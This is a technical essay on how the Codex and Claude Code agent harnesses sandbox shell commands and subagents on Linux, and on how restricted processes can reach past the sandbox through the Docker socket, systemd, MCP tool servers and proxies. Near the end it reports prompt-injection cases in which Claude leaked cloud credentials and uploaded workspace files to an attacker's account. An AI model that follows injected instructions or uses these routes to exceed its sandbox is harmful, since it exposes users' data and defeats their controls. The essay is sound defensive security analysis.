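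By default, the Codex agent has no network access and can typically touch only the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes how the Linux version worked in April 2026.

### How Codex runs `make test`

Suppose the main agent asks for `make test`. Codex runs it in five steps:

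1. The harness starts a second process from its own program file, under the name `codex-linux-sandbox`. The arguments contain the sandbox policy and the command.
2. The program checks its name at startup. Under this name it acts as a small sandbox helper, not as an agent.
3. The helper runs bubblewrap, which creates new namespaces with a restricted view of the file system and starts the helper again inside them.
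4. The helper sets no_new_privs and installs a seccomp filter against network access.
5. The helper calls execve and becomes the shell that runs `make test`.

| Process | View of the files | no_new_privs | Network filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Normal | 0 | No |
| Helper before bubblewrap | Normal | 0 | No |
| Shell, `make` and the test programs | Restricted | 1 | Yes |

Bubblewrap first makes the whole file system read-only and then adds exceptions. For the developer's project, the result is as follows:

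| Files | Access for the command |
|---|---|
| Everything not listed below | Read |
| The project directory | Read and write |
| `.git` and `.codex` in the project | Read |
| Files that the user's policy hides, such as `**/*.env` | None |

This limits the test script and every program it starts to writing inside the project, as the developer wanted. A seccomp filter alone could not do that. Even a descendant that creates its own user namespace can't make the read-only parts writable, because the kernel locks that setting.

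The two read-only directories matter because their contents affect what happens outside the sandbox. Git can run programs stored in `.git` when the developer commits her work, and `.codex` can hold the settings for future subagents. If one of these paths doesn't exist yet or goes through a symbolic link, bubblewrap blocks it by mounting `/dev/null` there. Otherwise, a command could create the missing directory or redirect the link.

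If several rules cover the same file, the most specific one applies. For example, a policy can allow writing to `/repo`, hide `/repo/a` and still allow writing to `/repo/a/b`. The helper looks for files that match the policy's patterns for hidden files only before the command starts, so the sandbox won't hide a matching file that appears while the command is running.

The command also gets its own process ID namespace, in which it can't refer to the harness or the developer's other programs. This prevents it from using `prlimit` to lower the harness's resource limits, for example. If network access is off, the command also gets its own network namespace, with no connection to the outside.

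### The network filter

The seccomp filter in OpenAI's code allows every system call it doesn't list. It blocks `socket` except for local sockets, and blocks `connect`, `bind`, `listen` and several related calls entirely. It also blocks `ptrace` and the three io_uring calls, which could otherwise weaken the filter. Blocked calls fail with "operation not permitted".

This filter is needed even in a network namespace without a connection, because the namespace doesn't isolate local sockets that have a path in the file system. Without the filter, a command could use one to contact a service outside the sandbox, such as the logging service in the first section's example. The filter prevents this by refusing `connect`, so it limits the command's authority as well as its permissions.

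The filter has to allow some communication. For instance, it permits `recvfrom` because tools such as `cargo clippy` use connected pairs of local sockets to manage their child processes.

An administrator can instead let commands reach selected servers through a proxy. Codex then keeps the separate network namespace and adds a bridge that carries traffic from the namespace over a local socket to the proxy outside. Once the bridge is running, the filter blocks new local sockets, so commands must use the bridge.

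In April 2026, OpenAI hardened the processes that run this bridge. They are less restricted than the sandboxed command but belong to the same user, so the command might have been able to read or change their memory, and thereby influence them, without gaining any privilege itself. The bridge processes now request kernel protection for their memory, and the filter blocks the two system calls that copy data directly between processes.

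### Why Codex restricts the helper and not the harness

The harness needs permissions that its commands should not have. It has to contact the model's servers and save its own records, and it may have to run an approved command outside the sandbox. If it restricted itself, it would lose these abilities until it exited. The helper can safely be restricted permanently because it runs only one command.

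An earlier version of Codex started a new thread in the harness, restricted only that thread, and launched the command from it, without using a separate helper. OpenAI's *fix* (change 1086 in the Codex repository) replaced this method because it needed different code from the macOS version and was harder to reason about. The current helper has only one thread when it applies its restrictions.

The helper is the harness's own program run under another name, because the developers wanted to keep distributing Codex as a single file. The two processes still have different permissions.

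### The order of the steps

An unprivileged thread must set no_new_privs before it can use Landlock or install a seccomp filter. The example code in *Landlock*, from the Linux kernel documentation, therefore sets the flag first.

OpenAI's fix, change 9250, made Codex set the `no_new_privs` flag before applying either restriction, to avoid errors caused by the wrong order. It also added a test that runs a command in the sandbox and checks that `NoNewPrivs` is 1 in the command's status file.

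Bubblewrap has to start before the helper sets no_new_privs. On some systems bubblewrap is a setuid program that needs root privileges to create the namespaces, and the flag would prevent it from getting them. A comment in OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support* (change 9938) gives this reason for setting the flag only when another restriction requires it.

The network filter also has to be applied after bubblewrap sets up the new network namespace. During that setup, bubblewrap opens a netlink socket, a type used to configure the kernel's network settings. The filter would refuse it because it isn't a local socket.

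### What the Landlock fallback covers

Codex originally used Landlock to restrict file access. Because its Landlock rules allowed writing to the whole project, Codex separately protected `.git` with a read-only mount. This required a user namespace, which some systems don't let ordinary users create. On those systems, the entire sandbox setup could fail until change 9250 made Codex skip the read-only mounts and apply the remaining restrictions.

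The bubblewrap version takes the opposite approach and never falls back to Landlock by itself. By March 2026 it was the default, as OpenAI's *linux sandbox* records. A user can still choose Landlock in the configuration, but it offers less protection:

| Protection | Bubblewrap | Landlock fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks writing outside the project | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only | Yes | No |
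| Hides chosen files | Yes | No |
| Gives commands their own process ID namespace | Yes | No |
| Sets no_new_privs and the network filter | Yes | Yes |

The second row differs from the README, which still mentions mount protections for the fallback. Change 9938 deleted the code that created them. Zerobox, a sandboxing program built on the Codex code, will not use its Landlock fallback if the policy restricts reading.

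The fallback also depends on the kernel version. If a kernel supports only some of the requested Landlock rules, the helper applies those and continues. It reports an error only if the kernel can't enforce any of them.

Failing instead of falling back is safer, but it can make Codex unusable. Version 0.115.0 switched to a bundled copy of bubblewrap, and commands began to fail on some Ubuntu systems. OpenAI traced the problem to an AppArmor profile that let Ubuntu's own `/usr/bin/bwrap` create user namespaces but didn't apply to copies elsewhere. Codex now prefers the system's version. It ignores any `bwrap` in the current directory so a project can't supply a fake one.

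That fix caused another problem, because older versions of bubblewrap lack an option that Codex used. Switching to Landlock would have avoided the error, but OpenAI rejected this as a general solution because it weakens the default sandbox. Codex can now run older versions without the option, and warns the user at startup if bubblewrap can't create user namespaces.

### Two trees that don't match

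Now suppose the main agent runs `make test` and also starts a subagent, which runs `npm test`. The two trees look like this:

```
Agents                  Processes

main agent              Codex harness
└── subagent            ├── sandbox: shell → make → tests
                        └── sandbox: shell → npm → tests
```

Although the subagent is a child of the main agent, its command does not descend from the main agent's command, because both commands descend from the unrestricted harness. If the main agent's `make` added a second seccomp filter to itself, the subagent's `npm` wouldn't inherit it.

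OpenAI calls the conversations "agent threads", but they are not kernel threads. The harness creates them, sends them instructions and collects their results. In OpenAI's *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default*, change 13702, the code that starts a subagent looks up a saved copy of the shell environment for the subagent to inherit. Ordinary program code handles this inheritance, without using fork.

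The kernel and the harness therefore enforce different parts of the bound. Let S(a) be the set of permissions that the harness's policy allows agent a, and let d be any process that descends from one of a's sandboxed commands. If the sandbox works correctly, the kernel ensures that

P(d, t) ⊆ S(a)

for as long as d runs. For a subagent b to stay within the limits of its parent a, the harness also has to ensure that

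S(b) ⊆ S(a).

The kernel can't check the second condition because it has no record of which agent requested a command. A mistake in the harness can give the subagent a looser policy, and the kernel will enforce that policy as strictly as the correct one.

### How Codex chooses a subagent's policy

*Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, a set of training slides, lists three sandbox modes for Codex. `read-only` blocks writing without permission, `workspace-write` allows writing in the current directory, and `danger-full-access` turns the sandbox off.

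A subagent normally inherits the current policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. A user can also define a custom agent in a file with its own instructions, model and sandbox mode. If the file leaves out the sandbox mode, the subagent takes it from the parent session.

The documentation gives one case in which the parent's setting overrides the file. If the user has changed the sandbox or approval settings during the session, Codex applies the changes to each new subagent, whatever its file specifies. The same holds for `--yolo`, an option that turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests. Taken together, these rules give the following results:

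| Main agent's mode | Mode in the subagent's file | Subagent's mode |
|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write`, from the configuration | None | `workspace-write` |
| `workspace-write`, from the configuration | `read-only` | `read-only` |
| `read-only`, from the configuration | `workspace-write` | `workspace-write` |
| `read-only`, chosen during the session | `workspace-write` | `read-only` |
| No sandbox, because of `--yolo` | `read-only` | No sandbox |

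In the third row, the subagent can write files although the main agent can't. The documentation presents the sandbox setting mainly as a way to make an agent read-only, but it doesn't require the new mode to be stricter than the parent's. One of its examples is a browser-debugging agent with `workspace-write` in its file. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) states more simply that the parent's sandbox policy propagates to every child. OpenAI's more detailed account allows for exceptions like the one in the third row.

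The last row shows a different problem, in which the subagent stays within its parent's permissions but loses a restriction that the user wrote for it. A developer who relies on a read-only reviewer could be surprised that it can change files in a `--yolo` session.

The harness could solve both problems by intersecting the two policies, as the kernel does with seccomp filters. It would use the stricter of the two modes and allow writing only to directories that both policies permit. Until then, a developer who wants every subagent to be read-only should choose that mode during the session (the fourth row). She should also check any agent files that came with a project, because Codex reads them from the project's `.codex/agents` directory.

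The read-only rule for `.codex` stops a sandboxed command from writing a new agent file there that requests looser settings. Under the Landlock fallback, the command could write such a file.

Codex used to start a subagent only when the user explicitly asked for one, but version 0.142 added a proactive mode in which it can start one whenever it considers this useful, so users may notice subagents less than before. By default, Codex allows six open agent threads and only one level of subagents. These defaults limit the number of agents, but the sandbox's README describes no limit on the memory or processor time their commands use.

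### Approvals that spread between agents

A subagent can also ask the user for more permissions. In an interactive session, the request appears even if the user is viewing the main conversation, and a label shows which agent made it. The user can open that agent's conversation before deciding. If Codex can't show the request, as in an unattended run, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

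The user can also save her answer as a rule in Codex's execution policy. Change 13702 makes such a rule apply to the other agents by default, so if she permanently approves a command that a subagent needs for one task, the main agent and its other subagents can run it too.

OpenAI considers this close to the behavior it wants, since a user shouldn't have to approve the same command separately for each agent. But permissions can then pass from a subagent to its parent, which never happens with the kernel's inherited restrictions. The user may have approved the command because the subagent's task was harmless, but the saved rule applies regardless of the task.

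### Claude Code's subagents

In Claude Code, each subagent has its own list of tools, enforced by the harness rather than the kernel. The list limits what a subagent may request, but not what a program can do once it is running. A reviewer subagent with a shell but no file-editing tool can still edit files through shell commands unless a sandbox prevents it. A subagent's list also isn't guaranteed to be a subset of its parent's, so the harness has to check that too.

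A developer can apply kernel restrictions to all of Claude Code by starting it inside a sandbox. On Linux, ai-jail does this with bubblewrap for Claude Code, Codex and similar tools, and gives the agent access only to paths the user allows. Because the harness itself runs inside the sandbox, its subagents' commands inherit the sandbox's restrictions, whatever settings the harness applies to them.

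The outer sandbox can't treat two subagents differently, though, because it contains a single harness that serves both. The sandbox also has to let the harness reach the model's servers, so without a second sandbox around each command, the test script can reach them too.

### An agent started inside a restricted shell

The two trees do match if one agent starts another as an ordinary program. Suppose the main agent starts a second Codex harness by running `codex exec` through its sandboxed shell. The new harness descends from the restricted shell and inherits no_new_privs, the network filter and the restricted view of the files. It can't give its own agents more access than it has. Setting its sandbox mode to `danger-full-access` doesn't change this, because that setting only stops it from adding another sandbox.

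The subset claim now holds for the second agent without any help from its harness. Unfortunately, the harness also inherits restrictions that were meant for `make test`, and much of what it needs to do no longer works:

| What the second harness tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Contact the model's servers | Fails, because the filter refuses internet sockets |
| Save records outside the writable directories | Fails, because the files are read-only |
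| Start a setuid bubblewrap that needs root's privileges | Fails, because of no_new_privs |
| Create a network namespace with bubblewrap | Fails, because the filter refuses the netlink socket |
| Add another seccomp filter | Works |
| Add Landlock rules | Works, if the kernel supports Landlock |

The first failure is enough to stop an agent that uses a remote model. Running the model on the same machine may not help, because the filter also blocks `connect` for local sockets and the new network namespace has its own loopback interface.

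Seccomp and Landlock work in a nested sandbox because a process can always add such restrictions to those it inherited. Bubblewrap needs permissions to build its sandbox, and the outer sandbox may have removed them. In some containers, for example, Bubblewrap can't mount a new `/proc`. Codex tests for this error by running a trivial command first, and leaves out the new `/proc` if the test fails.

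Even filters that install without errors can be useless together. In normal mode, the Codex filter allows only local sockets. In Zerobox's version of the proxy mode, the filter allows only internet sockets, which it needs for the bridge. If a harness inside the first sandbox tried to run a command in proxy mode, the command would have both filters:

{local} ∩ {internet} = ∅

The command couldn't open any sockets.

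A developer who wants to nest agents therefore has to design the outer sandbox for the harness as well as its commands. The outer sandbox must let the harness connect to the model, write its records to a directory and create new namespaces. Each harness can then apply stricter limits to its own commands. The developer could instead approve running the second agent outside the sandbox, but that agent would then inherit none of the restrictions.

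### Approved commands outside the sandbox

The kernel can't lift the restrictions on a running command. If the developer approves more access, Codex has to start the command again. Suppose `make install` fails because it tries to write to a system directory. Codex can ask whether to run it outside the sandbox, and if she agrees, the unrestricted harness starts a new process without the helper:

| | First attempt | Approved attempt |
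|---|---|---|
| Parent | Sandbox helper | Harness |
| Writable files | The project, except `.git` and `.codex` | Any that the developer can write |
| no_new_privs | 1 | 0 |
| Network filter | Yes | No |
| Can `sudo` become root? | No | Yes, under its usual rules |

Every descendant of the new process is equally unrestricted. The subset claim is still true, but it doesn't cover the command because the process never descended from the restricted shell.

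The training slides list four approval modes. In `untrusted` mode, Codex asks before running any command that isn't on a trusted list. In `on-failure` mode, it asks to rerun a command outside the sandbox after the command has failed inside. The default mode, `on-request`, lets the agent decide when to ask for more access, and `never` turns off the requests. According to a code comment in change 9938, the retry after a failure needs no new approval if the harness has stored an earlier one.

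OpenAI argues that this design avoids constant interruptions, since Codex can do routine work in a sandbox within limits the user has already accepted and ask about the rest. Users who had to confirm every low-risk command would soon stop reading the requests, a problem OpenAI calls approval fatigue. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI also aims to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk ones explicit.

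Some way to leave the sandbox is necessary because ordinary work exceeds the default limits. For example, `git commit` writes to the read-only `.git` directory, and installing a package usually requires the network. If the only alternative were to turn off the sandbox for the whole session, many users would probably do that.

But the approved command gets far more access than it needs. `git commit` only has to write to one directory, yet outside the sandbox it can write to all of the developer's files and use the network. It may also run the project's checks, including scripts the agent has edited, so the developer may be allowing much more than the command suggests.

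A better approach would be to start the command in a new sandbox with only the extra access it needs, such as write access to `.git`. Codex's policies can already describe such exceptions. The harness would still have to work out what access the command needs, which the failed attempt may not reveal because programs often report only that the kernel refused an operation.

The other weakness is that the harness is unrestricted. It runs with all the developer's permissions while handling text from the model and from files she may not trust. A mistake in its approval code could let a command run without a sandbox. As Bolin noted, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool, so tools that run elsewhere need their own protection.

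An outer sandbox like ai-jail's limits the damage in both cases, because approved commands inherit the outer restrictions even when they run without the inner ones. The extra setup is worthwhile for work on untrusted code. Restrictions on individual commands may be enough for a developer's own projects if she treats each request to leave the sandbox as a request for nearly all her permissions.

### When the subagent runs elsewhere

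A main agent can also delegate work by sending a task description to a service on another machine. The service runs its own model and tools, and its processes don't descend from any on the developer's computer, so they inherit none of her restrictions. Her sandbox can block the connection to the service, but if it allows the connection, the service can use whatever access its operator gives it and any credentials the agent sends, such as a key for the project's online repository. The developer can provide a key that permits only the necessary actions, and the repository's server then enforces that limit.

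| How the subagent runs | What it inherits from the agent that started it | What enforces the bound |
|---|---|---|
| As a child process of the agent's restricted shell | All the shell's kernel restrictions | The kernel |
| As another conversation in the same harness | Only the settings that the harness copies | The harness chooses the policy, and the kernel enforces it on each sandboxed command |
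| As a remote service | No kernel restrictions | The service's own rules and the limits on the credentials it receives |

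## Services outside the process tree that act on a restricted program's request

Inherited restrictions apply to the process that makes a request, not to a service that carries it out. A test script with the no_new_privs flag, a strict seccomp filter and no Linux capabilities may still be able to get a system file changed if it can contact a service that runs as root. This is the most serious objection to relying on inheritance to contain agents, because a developer's machine runs many services that started before any sandbox did.

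### The Docker socket

Docker's command-line tool sends each request over a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine, to a daemon (a background service) that creates the container. According to Docker's security documentation, the daemon needs root privileges unless the user opts into Rootless mode, so only trusted users should control it. An ordinary feature of the daemon lets a caller share any of the machine's directories with a container, including the root directory (`/`), and the container can then change those files without restriction.

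Suppose the developer belongs to the group that may use Docker's socket. Her launcher restricts `make test` but leaves the socket accessible, and the test script requests a container from the Docker daemon.

| | Test script | Container created at its request |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | The sandboxed shell | Docker |
| no_new_privs | 1 | 0 by default |
| Linux capabilities | None | Docker's default selection, or more on request |
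| Files it may write | The project | Any directory that the request shares |
| Counts toward the agent's memory limit | Yes | No |

The kernel performs every check correctly, as it did with the logging service in the first section's example. It checks only whether the script may access the socket, and the script passes because fork copied the developer's group memberships, which no_new_privs doesn't remove. The script's own permissions never grow, so the subset claim remains true.

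The script's authority is much larger than its permissions. Let s₁ to sₙ be the programs outside the sandbox that act on process d's requests or on data it leaves behind, and let E(s, d) be the effects that d can bring about through program s. The authority of d at time t is then

P(d, t) ∪ E(s₁, d) ∪ … ∪ E(sₙ, d)

Kernel restrictions on d affect only P(d, t) and the list of programs that d can reach. Rootless mode instead limits one of those programs, the daemon, which then runs as user 1000 and can't overwrite root's files. But the daemon can still write anywhere in the developer's home directory, which her original rule was meant to prevent.

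### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the general problem through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler that kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the operating system let the compiler write to any file there. A user could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it.

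The compiler had authority from two sources, its caller and its own installation, and couldn't specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy therefore calls it a confused deputy. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the compiler's code would have needed a change for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also had kinds of authority that didn't involve files.

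Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. This is different from a Linux capability. The user would give the compiler a reference to the output file, but couldn't give it one to the billing file because he had none. Linux file descriptors can be used the same way. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with few permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which no longer has to open the file by name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence protected data.

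Docker's daemon creates containers for every caller it admits, so it isn't a confused deputy when it creates one for the test script. A program that sends requests to the daemon on behalf of other people can be one. Docker's documentation gives the example of a web server that creates containers for its users. If the server doesn't carefully check the parameters users supply, a malicious user could make it create arbitrary containers. A harness that runs Docker commands for a model is in a similar position.

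### Other routes past the restrictions

The same problem exists without Docker. On most Linux desktops, systemd runs a separate instance for each user, and programs can ask it to start another program as a background service by sending a request over D-Bus, a message system for local programs. The new process descends from systemd, so it doesn't inherit the caller's restrictions. This happens even though the process runs as user 1000 and no root service is involved. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox describes a similar case on WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. When a Linux program starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request over a Unix socket to Windows, where the Linux sandbox has no effect.

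Tool servers provide another route out of the sandbox, one that doesn't need a socket inside it. They are programs that give the model extra tools, such as database access, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Claude Code, local MCP servers run with the developer's full access, as do hooks, the commands that the harness runs at set moments. The test script can't call a tool server directly, but the harness adds the script's output to the prompt, and the model may respond by calling a tool. The model has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because the call has the same permissions whether the developer's instructions or the script's output prompted it.

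Security researchers call text that steers a model in this way a prompt injection. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) points out that such text violates no system call policy, and that if an agent delegates work to a subagent with more power, the operating system treats this as normal communication between processes.

Models resist many of these attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Models are much less resistant if the instructions appear to come from the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.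 A builder therefore can't rely on the model to decide which requests should run with the tool server's permissions.

A process can also receive open files from another process. The sender attaches a file descriptor to a message on a Unix socket, and the kernel gives the receiver its own descriptor for the same open file. Since the kernel checked access when the sender opened the file, the receiver can use a file that it couldn't have opened itself. For example, a backup service might pass each client a descriptor for an archive outside the project. This expands the script's own permissions, so the subset claim is false. According to the Linux kernel documentation, no_new_privs doesn't prevent this.

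Passing a descriptor can also tighten a sandbox, as in Hardy's solution. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a guide based on Anthropic's sandbox software, recommends passing a program one connected socket instead of allowing all local networking.

In the remaining route, a restricted program writes a file that an unrestricted program executes later, possibly days later. Git, for example, runs programs called hooks that are stored in `.git`. Anthropic's post describes a similar flaw in Claude Code. A repository could contain a settings file that defined a Claude Code hook, which the harness ran at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed the harness to wait for the developer's answer before processing the project's settings.

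### How Anthropic's sandbox-runtime handles sockets

Claude Code restricts shell commands with Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap's restricted view of the filesystem with a separate network namespace and a seccomp filter. The filter addresses the Docker problem by blocking any `socket` call that would create a Unix socket.

A seccomp filter can't refuse Docker's socket while allowing other Unix sockets, because it can't read the path that a program later passes to `connect`. According to the troubleshooting guide for Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, the filter refuses the socket before the kernel considers any path, so giving a command access to the socket file doesn't help. Users can permit individual socket paths on macOS, but on Linux they can only permit all Unix sockets or none.

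Codex's filter takes the opposite approach, since it lets commands create Unix sockets but refuses `connect`. Sandbox-runtime has to allow `connect` because commands use it to reach the network. A download with `curl` works as follows:

1. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` direct `curl` to a port inside the network namespace. It connects with an internet socket, which the filter allows.
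2. A relay program called socat listens on that port and forwards the traffic over a Unix socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. The relay can do this because it starts without the filter.
3. The proxy checks the requested host name against the allowed domains and either makes the connection or refuses it.

The proxy can become a confused deputy because it can reach local services on the developer's machine that the command can't. A command could use the proxy to reach those services through an allowed host name that resolves to a local address. Since version 2.1.284 of Claude Code, the proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, except `localhost` names. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

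The proxy can also add credentials to a command's requests. If the developer masks her GitHub token, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to the hosts she has chosen. This prevents the test script from stealing the token, but while the script runs, it can still use the token for anything that GitHub and the token allow.

Anthropic states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary" and documents several limits:

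- The filter for Unix sockets is an optional component. Without it, the sandbox still starts but doesn't block these sockets.
- The proxy relies on the host name that the client supplies, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A command may therefore be able to reach a host that isn't on the list.
- Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can also let a command upload private data there.
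- The sandbox covers only shell commands, so MCP servers, hooks and Claude's own file tools run outside it.

According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, versions of the runtime before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains, which should have been the strictest setting.

Blocking all Unix sockets also breaks useful programs. If the developer's SSH keys are in an agent program that signs data on request, `git push` can't connect to that program's socket to use them. The resulting error message may report only that permission was denied, with no mention of the sandbox. Clipboard tools can also fail, as can the Jest test runner when it uses the file-watching service `watchman`.

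Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running selected commands, such as `docker compose`, outside it, but warns that Claude can edit the file that specifies which containers `docker compose` creates. Exempting one command can therefore give the agent broad authority.

### Protecting files that run later

Sandbox-runtime prevents commands from changing many files that other programs execute or use as settings, including shell startup files, editor settings, Git hooks, and the files that define Claude Code's own hooks, subagents and MCP servers. If a protected file doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs. The user can't exempt individual files.

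The protection makes `git merge` fail if it has to replace a protected file. If the system kills a session abruptly, the empty files stay behind and can prevent Claude Code from saving new settings.

Such a list can't include the project's source code, because the agent's job is to change it. If the agent edits the `Makefile` and the developer then runs `make` in her own terminal, the new commands run without a sandbox. To prevent this, she has to review the changes first or run her own builds in a sandbox.

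### Checking socket paths and callers

In April 2026, Günther Noack added a Landlock access right to the Linux kernel that controls connections to Unix sockets with a path. A sandbox could use the right to permit connections to the SSH agent's socket and refuse connections to Docker's. As with files, a program can't evade Landlock's check by changing the path in memory.

The sandbox Landstrip has already switched to this method. *landstrip 0.9.0* (Sakkinen, 2026) describes a version in which a supervisor outside the sandbox checked socket paths. Sakkinen later announced that version 0.9.6 uses the Landlock right, added in Linux 7.1, and falls back on seccomp if the kernel lacks it.

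Some Unix sockets have an abstract name, which exists only in the kernel and not in the file system. File permissions and a restricted view of the files don't affect these sockets, and Landstrip 0.9.0's supervisor didn't check them either. A process in a separate network namespace can't reach abstract sockets outside it. Landlock doesn't need a namespace to prevent a restricted process from connecting to abstract sockets created outside its group of Landlock-restricted processes. It does this through a setting that the Linux kernel documentation calls a scope.

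If a socket has a path, the sandbox can block access to it by hiding the socket file from the command. Making the directory read-only isn't enough, because connecting to a socket doesn't change any file.

When a process connects over a Unix socket, the service can also check the caller's user ID and process ID, which the kernel provides. However, the test script and the developer's terminal both run as user 1000, so the user ID doesn't distinguish them. The developer could give the agent its own account and keep that account out of Docker's group. She would then need a privileged launcher to switch accounts, and both accounts would need access to the project files. A service could instead ask her to confirm each request, but approval fatigue would weaken this check. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

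### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs the agent's commands on a separate kernel with its own processes and file system. The commands can't use the host's Unix sockets unless someone forwards those sockets into the virtual machine. If the tests need Docker, the developer can install a daemon inside the virtual machine, where its root privileges don't extend to her files on the host. She still has to be careful about what she shares, because according to Docker's documentation, nothing prevents a user from sharing the host's whole file system with a virtual machine.

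Anthropic built Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, around a virtual machine on the user's computer. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that calls the model outside and left code execution inside. According to Anthropic's support pages, new sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, but existing desktop installations can still run locally.

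It also moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the host. In this design, a program inside the virtual machine can therefore still ask those servers to act for it. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine.

Each of these defenses leaves some routes open:

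| Defense | Closes | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network namespace | Abstract sockets and direct network access | Sockets with a path, tool servers, files run later | Most database clients and other programs that ignore the proxy fail |
| Restricted view of the files | Hidden sockets and changes to protected files | Abstract sockets, tool servers, project source code | Some Git operations fail |
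| Seccomp filter against Unix sockets | New Unix sockets and the descriptors they could carry | Inherited sockets, tool servers, files run later | SSH agents and clipboard tools can fail |
| Landlock rules for sockets | Sockets that the rules don't permit | Permitted services, tool servers | Needs a recent kernel for path rules |
| Checks by the service | Unwanted requests to that service | All other services | A separate account or more prompts |
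| Virtual machine | The host's local sockets | Shared folders, permitted network services, tool servers on the host | Slower startup and less monitoring |

Even a virtual machine with a short list of allowed domains can leak files. Cowork's list included Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher demonstrated an attack in which a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

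Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function the domain offers. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's own session token, so uploads with another key now fail. The virtual machine's restrictions had worked throughout, and no process had gained a permission. The kernel can limit what a descendant process does directly, but what the descendant can accomplish also depends on which services it can reach and what they will do at its request.
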